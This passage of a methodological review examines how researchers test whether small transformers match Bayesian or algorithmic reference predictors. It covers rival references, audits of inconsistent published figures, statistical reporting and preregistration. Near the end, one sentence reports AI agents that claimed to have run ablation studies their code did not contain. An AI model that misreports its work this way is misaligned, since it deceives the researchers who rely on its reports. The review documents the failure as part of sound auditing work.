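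A simple predictor can also be the original system without the part that supposedly matters. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed the language models from three forecasting systems built around them. The much smaller systems that remained forecast as well as the originals or better, so the originals' accuracy was no evidence that the language models contributed anything.

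### Checking the measure with a wrong reference

A measure of distance is useful only if it gets worse when the reference is wrong. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) applied this idea to 18 scores for how well a description fits a neuron. They removed half of a description's labels at random in one test, added labels in the other, and checked whether the score fell. Only five scores passed both tests.

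One of the failures was recall, the share of a neuron's active inputs that fit the description. For a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, "animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet". Squared correlation has a similar weakness, since it barely penalises the late forecaster in the bijection task. Researchers can find such weaknesses in advance by replacing the reference with a deliberately wrong one.

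### Two references that agree on long contexts

A plausible rival reference is harder to rule out than a deliberately wrong one. Suppose each output is y = wx plus noise with variance 0.25, where the single weight w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The least-squares estimate of w is Σxy/S, where S is the sum of the squared inputs seen so far.

The Bayesian estimate, the posterior mean, also uses the prior. It averages the least-squares estimate and the prior mean of 0, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The data have precision S/0.25 and the prior has precision 1, so the Bayesian estimate is the least-squares estimate multiplied by

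(S/0.25) / (S/0.25 + 1) = S/(S + 0.25).

Akyürek and colleagues give ridge regression as the general formula for several weights. Ridge regression is a version of least squares that penalises large weights, and here the penalty equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

| S | Bayesian multiplier | Expected squared error in w, Bayesian | Expected squared error in w, least squares | Difference |
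|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.952 | 0.0476 | 0.05 | 0.0024 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.01235 | 0.0125 | 0.00015 |

If every input is 1 or −1, S is the number of examples. Averaged over contexts of 1 to 40 examples, the difference in squared error is only 0.0021, and 58% of it comes from the contexts with a single example. With a tolerance of 0.01, a network that computes exact least squares would match the Bayesian reference on average, even though its excess error after one example is five times the tolerance. A curve dominated by long contexts can't separate the two references, so the researcher has to test short contexts or compare the network's implied weight with the least-squares weight at S = 1, where the Bayesian weight is 0.8 of the least-squares weight.

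Without noise, even short contexts don't distinguish the Bayesian reference from least squares, because the multiplier is 1 as soon as S is above zero. Akyürek and colleagues therefore varied the noise and the prior variance. They compared the transformer with ridge regression at several penalties, using contexts with fewer examples than coefficients. For every combination of variances, ridge regression fitted the transformer best with the penalty from the Bayesian formula. This is much stronger evidence for the Bayesian reference than a match on noiseless data, because least squares could have fitted better.

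### Least squares or gradient descent?

Researchers also disagree about how transformers solve regression. Gradient descent is one way to approach the least-squares answer, in steps that each reduce the squared error on the examples. Two networks could therefore give the same final prediction even if only one of them uses gradient descent.

Starting from a weight of zero, one gradient descent step with step size η gives the weight ηΣxy. The prediction for a new input is then the sum of the earlier outputs, each multiplied by η and by the product of its own input and the new one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can compute such a sum in one layer. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) credits von Oswald and colleagues with a transformer construction that carries out this step, and proves that training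 can produce transformers that learn linear models from examples. The construction shows only that a transformer could carry out the step, so whether trained transformers do so remains an open question.

In the one-weight example, a single gradient step multiplies the least-squares estimate by ηS. With η = 0.8 and S = 1, this is 0.8, exactly the Bayesian multiplier. At S = 0.25, the gradient multiplier is 0.2 and the Bayesian multiplier is 0.5. At S = 2, they are 1.6 and 0.89. A researcher who tests only one value of S could therefore mistake a gradient step for Bayesian inference.

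Akyürek and colleagues found that the best-fitting candidate depends on the number of layers. One-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. But the gradient step was still a poor fit to the one-layer transformers, so a reference can be the closest of several candidates without matching the model.

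They also used probes to recover Σxy from around layer 7 of a trained transformer and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. Their null system was a transformer trained with the same fixed weights in every sequence, so it didn't need to infer them. Probes recovered Σxy much less well from this network, so the result isn't just a product of the probe. However, it doesn't distinguish gradient descent from the closed-form solution, because both use Σxy.

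*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares how fast a transformer's predictions improve from layer to layer with how fast gradient descent and Iterative Newton improve from step to step. Iterative Newton repeatedly improves an estimate of the matrix inverse that least squares requires. With one weight, gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by a constant at each step, while Iterative Newton squares it. Starting from an error of 50%, Iterative Newton reaches 0.0015% in four steps, while gradient descent needs 15 if each step halves the error.

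Fu and colleagues trained a separate output stage for each layer to get its prediction. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient steps. Gradient descent also slows down when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, but such inputs barely affected the transformer. The results are good evidence that these deep transformers don't use ordinary gradient descent.

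The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. Fu and colleagues mention a later variant of gradient descent that converges as fast by approximating the inverse implicitly. They count this as support, which is reasonable for their claim about speed but doesn't settle which algorithm the network uses. Their two similarity measures are also cosines, which ignore overall scale, so in the one-weight example the least-squares, Bayesian and gradient-descent weights all have a cosine of 1 with each other. Fu and colleagues also cite a proof that a gradient step is optimal for a single layer of linear attention, so both sides may be right about different networks.

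Two papers on very small transformers favour a direct solution. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes least squares without gradient steps, and describes the experimental evidence for gradient descent as unclear. However, it used least-squares estimates instead of actual outputs as training targets. A network trained this way should approach least squares however noisy the data are, so the match can't show that a network trained on actual outputs would compute least squares rather than the Bayesian estimate. The paper acknowledges that actual outputs would be a more natural target.

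*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) finds that gradient descent needs four steps to perform comparably to the closed-form solution. A known construction for implementing gradient descent in a transformer requires a larger model than the one tested, even for two steps. The tested transformer is therefore unlikely to perform four steps, although it could have learned a more compact way to do so.

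### Four candidate predictors

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. They distinguished between four candidate predictors, which differ in the information they have and the statistics they use.

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
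|---|---|---|
| Estimates probabilities from the current sequence | 1-Gen | 2-Gen |
| Identifies which training chain produced the sequence | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |

On a long sequence from a training chain, 2-Gen and 2-Mem make nearly the same forecasts, because both approach the chain's true transition probabilities. On a new chain, 2-Mem still bases its forecasts on the training chains, so they are usually wrong. Gibson and colleagues therefore measured the KL divergence between each predictor and the transformer on both kinds of chain and averaged the results. The average could hide a large mismatch on one kind, but they also plotted the loss for each kind separately.

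Early in training, the transformer was closest to 1-Gen. With few training chains, it then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem. With many chains, it switched abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. With an intermediate number, it reached 2-Gen first and later moved to 2-Mem, the same order that Wurgaft and colleagues found with their urns.

With many chains, the transformer can appear close to both 1-Gen and 1-Mem. Gibson and colleagues explain that both predictors are then fairly close to a uniform forecast, which gives each state a 10% probability. Without the uniform forecast as a control, a reader could take this closeness as evidence of memorisation.

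When the transformer behaved like 2-Gen, its second layer attended mainly to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, but when it behaved like 2-Mem, that layer spread its attention widely over the sequence. Mean ablation of one connection at a time revealed a separate circuit for each of the four predictors. However, a simplified version of the 2-Mem circuit can also produce 2-Gen forecasts in some settings, so a match with 2-Gen doesn't show which circuit produced the forecasts.

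## Audits and recalculation: common reporting failures

Controls and ablations require new experiments, but readers can check some claims using only the published numbers. One measure of the distance between two forecasts limits the possible values of another, the averages for shorter and longer sequences determine the average over the extra positions, and a formula gives some baselines. The calculations below are this report's own and use the latest version of the wind-tunnel paper by Agarwal and colleagues. Such calculations can show that published figures are inconsistent, but usually not which figure is wrong.

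### Two distances that don't fit together

For the hidden-Markov task, Agarwal and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018. These values are inconsistent. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance can be at most √(0.00011/2), or about 0.0074, at that KL divergence. A distance of 0.018 would need a KL divergence of at least 0.00065 nats, about six times the reported value. If they left the factor of one half out of their definition of total variation, the limit doubles to 0.0148, which is still below 0.018.

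The bijection figures have a milder version of the problem. The printed KL divergence limits the total variation distance to 0.020, but the reported distance is 0.027. A missing factor of one half could explain the conflict, because it would raise the limit to 0.041.

Several innocent explanations are possible. Agarwal and colleagues may have calculated the two distances on different test sequences or for different networks. They may have used the next symbol for one distance and the hidden state for the other, since they define the reference both ways. In the bijection task, their program may also have skipped outputs with a reference probability of zero, so that any probability the model gave to used-up outputs would add to the total variation distance but not to the KL divergence. This last explanation doesn't work for the hidden-Markov task, where every state and symbol has a positive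 probability.

Both distances are hard to reconcile with the reported entropy error of 0.000075 bits. Suppose the reference gives two outcomes probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the model moves 1.8 percentage points from the first to the second. The total variation distance is 0.018, and the entropy changes by 0.016 bits, more than 200 times the reported error. A smaller shift between the same outcomes, with a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats, still changes the entropy by 0.005 bits. Some forecast errors barely change the entropy, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them did.

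The order of averaging might explain this. If errors of about 0.005 bits scatter evenly around zero, averaging the entropies over 2,000 sequences before comparing them with the reference leaves a difference of about 0.0001 bits, close to the published figure. The error on a typical sequence would then be thousandths of a bit, which is still a good match but much less close than the published figure implies. This is a guess, because the printed formula doesn't specify the order, but checking the original code could settle the question.

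### The error after position 20

The hidden-Markov transformer's average entropy errors at 20, 30 and 50 steps (0.000075, 0.0125 and 0.0288 bits) all include the first 20 positions, the training length, so the 30- and 50-step averages understate the error at later positions. The transformer's predictions use only earlier tokens, so its error at position 10 should not depend on whether the sequence continues to position 20 or 50. The total error over 30 steps is 30 × 0.0125, or 0.375 bits, and the first 20 positions account for only 0.0015 of that. The last ten positions therefore average 0.037 bits. The same subtraction gives an average of 0.053 bits for positions 31 to 50.

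| Positions | Average entropy error (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0.000075 |
| 21 to 30 | 0.037 |
| 31 to 50 | 0.053 |

The average over the first ten positions beyond the training length is about 500 times the average up to that length. Agarwal and colleagues, however, base their claim of a general procedure on a smooth rise "with no discontinuity" at position 20.

The averages limit how gradual the increase can be. If the error never falls from one position to the next, the error at each position up to 30 is at most 0.053 bits, the average over the positions that follow. Positions 26 to 30 then contribute at most 0.27 bits to the total of 0.37, so positions 21 to 25 contribute at least 0.107 bits. The error must therefore reach at least 0.021 bits by position 25, nearly 300 times the average over the first 20 positions.

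A rise over five positions can look smooth in a plot, especially if the vertical axis also includes the multilayer perceptron's error of 0.4 bits. On a logarithmic axis, the change around position 20 would be hard to miss. The error may also have started to rise shortly before position 20, which the average wouldn't show. The forecasts on longer sequences still aren't bad, since 0.053 bits is small compared with the perceptron's error, but the rise undermines the argument that the network does the same thing at every position. The most likely cause, mentioned in the section on ablations, is that training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond 20.

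### Rounding noise

Agarwal and colleagues wrongly describe the bijection transformer's error of 0.003 bits as smaller than single-precision noise. Single-precision rounding shifts the reference's starting entropy by at most 0.00000024 bits, so the error is more than 12,000 times larger.

They may have been thinking of half precision, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. Half-precision numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.0039 apart, so rounding can shift an entropy by up to 0.002 bits, which is at least comparable to the error. The sentence wrongly suggests that no measurable difference from the ideal remains. The difference is measurable, but it can be disregarded because it is far below the 0.22-bit error of a forecaster that always updates one pair late.

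### Two transformers on the same task

The wind-tunnel paper's abstract gives the accuracy as 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ bits, which fits the main experiment's results on the two tasks (0.003 and 0.000075 bits). The range would be 0.007 to 0.049 bits for the transformers in the architecture comparison.

The choice of transformer reverses one of the conclusions. Mamba, a recurrent architecture that carries forward a summary of the sequence and updates it by a rule that depends on the current input, had an error of 0.024 bits (0.027 in another passage). This was about half the error of the transformer in the same comparison. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Mamba did better because its updates are ideal for tracking a hidden state. But the transformer in the main experiment had an error about 320 times smaller than Mamba's.

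Comparing architectures under a common training set-up is reasonable, even if a different set-up would have suited one of them better. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their comparison describes what each architecture achieved under standard training, not what it is capable of. But if changing the set-up can change a transformer's error by a factor of 650, a twofold difference in error between architectures is weak evidence that one has the better mechanism.

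### How orthogonal random vectors are

The section on ablations compared the first layer's keys, whose average absolute cosine was 0.052, with a chance value of 0.058 instead of the printed 0.082. For independent random directions in d dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√d and an average absolute value of about √(2/(πd)), which gives 0.058 for the 192 dimensions here. A value of 0.082 would fit about 95 dimensions.

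With 20 symbols there are 190 pairs, so the average for random vectors has a standard error of about 0.003. The keys' average is within two standard errors of the value expected for 20 random vectors. In the hidden-Markov task, the average is 0.061 in 256 dimensions, where chance is 0.050, so those keys are slightly *less* perpendicular than random vectors.

The figure of 0.082 probably comes from an untrained network, which calculates its keys by multiplying random symbol vectors by a random matrix. The vectors and the matrix each add variation to the cosine, so the variance doubles and the expected average becomes √(4/(π × 192)), or 0.081. If so, Agarwal and colleagues chose a good baseline and only mislabeled it, and training did make the keys closer to perpendicular. But training brought them only to about the level of random directions, so their geometry is not evidence of a specially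 built frame.

### Which findings survive

| Finding | After recalculation |
|---|---|
| Small transformers come close to the Bayesian reference | Holds. Even the weaker pair of networks has errors of only 0.007 and 0.049 bits |
| They do far better than multilayer perceptrons | Holds, but on the hidden-Markov task the weaker transformer's advantage is a factor of 8 instead of about 5,500 |
| The forecasts stay close on longer sequences | Holds, with errors of about 0.05 bits. The evidence for one procedure at all positions is weak |
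| Mamba is better than a transformer at tracking hidden states | True of one transformer and false of the other |
| The first layer's keys form a special perpendicular frame | The cosines don't support it. The damage from removing one head remains as evidence that the head matters |

The central behavioural result is robust because the simple alternatives are much worse. Claims about extreme precision and internal geometry hold up least well.

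### "Statistically indistinguishable"

Another failure is using statistical terms without running a statistical test. In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, Zhang and Xing (2026) trained a Mamba-like network with about 4,200 parameters to predict noisy sequences. In each sequence, a hidden state of four numbers changes at random, and the network sees two noisy mixtures of these numbers. The reference is the posterior mean of the next observation, which they call the oracle's prediction. They prove that a sufficiently expressive, ideally trained network approaches this reference as the sequence grows, then evaluate a real network with 32 past observations.

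As the number of training tasks grew, the network's average squared error approached the oracle's. Zhang and Xing write that the network's predictions are "statistically indistinguishable from the oracle's", based on a histogram of prediction errors on 1,000 test sequences. They report no significance test, confidence interval, tolerance or number of training runs.

Such a histogram can hide a large mismatch because it shows errors relative to the actual outcomes, which are noisy. Suppose the oracle's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the network's predictions typically differ from the oracle's by 0.36. The network's errors then have a standard deviation of about 1.06. Even a formal test comparing the standard deviations of two independent sets of 1,000 errors would detect the difference only about half the time, and few readers would see it in a plot.

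Zhang and Xing had both predictions for every test sequence, so they could have averaged the squared difference between the two predictions. This average is the Bayes gap from the theory section, and it doesn't include the noise in the outcomes. If they had also reported a bootstrap interval across sequences and set a tolerance, readers could have checked the claim of "indistinguishable".

The oracle is an approximation that averages the predictions from 1,000 sampled sets of process parameters. If the samples are independent, this adds only a thousandth of the variance between those predictions to the oracle's squared error, so 1,000 samples are probably enough. A sampler that missed part of the posterior would be a more serious problem, and drawing more samples might not help.

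The transformer that Zhang and Xing use for comparison is a weak control. It has a single layer of linear attention and no position information, so it can't tell the order in which earlier observations arrived, which is essential for tracking a changing state. Its higher error supports the claim that this particular network is unsuitable, but is weak evidence about transformers with several layers and position information. Zhang and Xing acknowledge that their models are simplified and that larger ones still need testing.

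### Undisclosed causal assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked across the field for a recurring failure, which is making causal claims without stating the assumptions they depend on. They distinguish validation metrics from identification assumptions. The metrics measure what happened in an experiment, such as how much the output changed after an intervention. The assumptions are the conditions under which that change shows that a particular mechanism was responsible.

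Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues patched the direction that seemed to carry a certain feature, and the output changed as expected. But activating a perpendicular direction had the same effect, so the result gave the wrong impression of the mechanism and didn't show that the network normally used the first direction.

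Lin and Liu first coded ten well-known papers, chosen to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders (tools that split a network's activity into many rarely active features), causal abstraction and probing. One person did the coding and searched the main texts.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper disclose its identification assumptions? | 0 (in a dedicated section) | 6 | 4 |
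| Does it test whether they could be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a validation metric as causal support? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that clearly separated validation from identification were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so they don't claim the shares hold for the whole field.

Two people then independently coded 30 papers. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, and counted between 19 and 26 that treated a validation metric as causal support, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The zero out of 30, which Lin and Liu call their robust finding, is weaker than the zero out of ten because the coders saw only each paper's abstract and basic details such as its title and venue. An abstract can hardly show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the count would probably have been zero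 even if some papers had one. Lin and Liu defend the method as an audit of the part that most readers see, which is a fair purpose but supports a claim about abstracts only.

The coders also disagreed often. They gave the same label for disclosure of assumptions to 57% of papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved, was 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would be easy to code. But a vague coding rule or the lack of full texts would explain it just as well.

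Their recommendation doesn't depend on the exact counts. They ask for an abstract that states whether a claim is causal and names the strategy behind it, a numbered list of assumptions, a test or possible counterevidence for each core assumption, and a discussion of what changes if an assumption fails. They expect some papers to respond with boilerplate and want reviewers to look for substantive assumptions. Papers claiming that a model matches a reference would benefit from the same list, starting with the assumption that the test data follow the prior behind the reference.

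### Checking claims against each other and against code

Two correct experiments can also appear to contradict each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about how networks learn the operations of mathematical groups. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison of their results.

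Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and corrections too small for a paper, and where guidelines develop from these discussions. Their initial list covers familiar failures, such as hand-picked examples, missing checks on random networks and causal claims without interventions, but they didn't carry out a systematic audit. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

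Lan and colleagues' most useful idea is to record what each claim depends on. If researchers withdrew or corrected a number, everyone could see which conclusions relied on it. In the wind-tunnel paper, for example, the conclusion about Mamba depends on the transformer error of 0.049 bits, while the abstract's claim about precision depends on 0.000075. Readers currently have to compare distant passages to find this out. Whether researchers would maintain such records is uncertain, and Lan and colleagues admit that their platform still has to attract users.

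*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that evaluates interpretability research by checking the code and data along with the paper. It was applied to 30 research outputs by humans and AI agents. Its evaluations agreed with those of human experts, and it also found 51 issues that human reviewers had overlooked. That count alone doesn't show how serious the issues were or how often the system raised false alarms.

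In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan described a system that checks whether research followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases. One failure he described was AI agents claiming to have done ablation studies when their code showed otherwise. Recalculating from a paper's text could not expose an invented but consistent result. Access to the code would also resolve most of the open questions about the wind-tunnel figures, including the order of averaging and which network produced each number.

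### Preregistration

Code shows what researchers did, but not when they decided to do it. Researchers preregister a test by recording its hypothesis, measure and pass mark before collecting the data for it. A dated record is the simplest evidence that they didn't choose the pass mark to fit the result.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, makes preregistration the first part of a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

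1. Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and only then generate the networks that will test it.
2. Change the mechanism inside the networks, with controls for general damage, and measure how the effect grows with the size of the change.
3. Apply the claim to a new setting without readjusting anything.

Bugaud demonstrates this on small recurrent networks, with a mechanism involving parts of the internal state that the input doesn't affect. On 300 new networks, the registered score ranked a positive case above a negative one 97% of the time. Interventions on the mechanism had the predicted effect in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

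Thirteen of Bugaud's 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds, and these failures are just as informative. If each of 15 false hypotheses had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 54% of the time and at least two would pass 17% of the time. A reader who saw only the two successes could not calculate this. Bugaud's later results are far too consistent to be luck, but many papers have no second and third stage. The demonstration also uses simple networks that researchers can train by the hundred. This is impossible for large language models, so the new test cases for them would have to be prompts or tasks.

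Other researchers have preregistered less tidy projects. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the Mamba-2 architecture, registered its main interventions and predictions in advance, added two later experiments as dated amendments, and labelled the controls from the revision stage as post hoc. The researchers then repeated 102 of the study's conditions on a second collection of texts. One pattern, which involved line breaks, was specific to the first collection, so they gave it less weight in the paper.

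*Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) also registers what happens if a test fails. The researchers must suspend the claim, run a fixed set of diagnostics, and set any new threshold before collecting the data it applies to. They had to do this once. They also interpret a result only if the control networks show no significant effect, a rule they adopted after a leak in their analysis produced spurious significance. This check is valuable, but controls can also pass because there is too little data to reveal a leak.

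Preregistration depends on enforcement. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the plans are timestamped text files in a public repository, but the paper acknowledges that there is no evidence that the script meant to enforce them ever ran. It also mentions an older objection that preregistration does nothing about the "file drawer" of studies left unpublished because they found nothing. One remedy is the registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan before any results exist. A NeurIPS workshop tried this format in 2020.

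Preregistering the network, distance and tolerance would have made clear which of the wind-tunnel paper's two transformer results was the main one. Only careful checking could have caught the paper's remark about single precision and its mislabelled cosine baseline.

### A short reporting list

1. Give the formula and unit for every distance, including the order of the two forecasts in the KL divergence, the factor of one half in total variation, and the order of averaging. Then check that the distances are compatible. The hidden-Markov figures break Pinsker's inequality under either definition of total variation.
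2. Name the network and test set behind each number. Two transformers with errors of 0.000075 and 0.049 bits support opposite conclusions about Mamba.
3. Report positions beyond the training length separately, on a logarithmic scale if the errors differ greatly. The average over 30 steps hides an increase of about 500 times.
4. State the numerical error of the reference in the same unit as the model's error. A difference of 0.003 bits is not single-precision noise.
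5. Explain how the random baseline was made, and calculate it from a formula where one exists. Keys with an average cosine of 0.052 look special next to 0.082 and ordinary next to 0.058.
6. Replace "indistinguishable" with a paired difference, a confidence interval and a tolerance, and state the number of training runs. Zhang and Xing's histogram could hide a difference of a third of the oracle's typical error. Asiaee notes that intervention results, too, usually appear as single numbers.
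7. List the assumptions that connect the measurement to any claim about mechanism, with a result that would count against each. None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu read had a section for this.
8. Report every hypothesis tested, and mark which tests came after the data. Bugaud's two successes mean more because the 13 failures are there to compare them with.
9. Publish the code and the individual forecasts of both model and reference. Without them, nobody can tell a mislabelled number from a wrong one, or notice an ablation that never took place.
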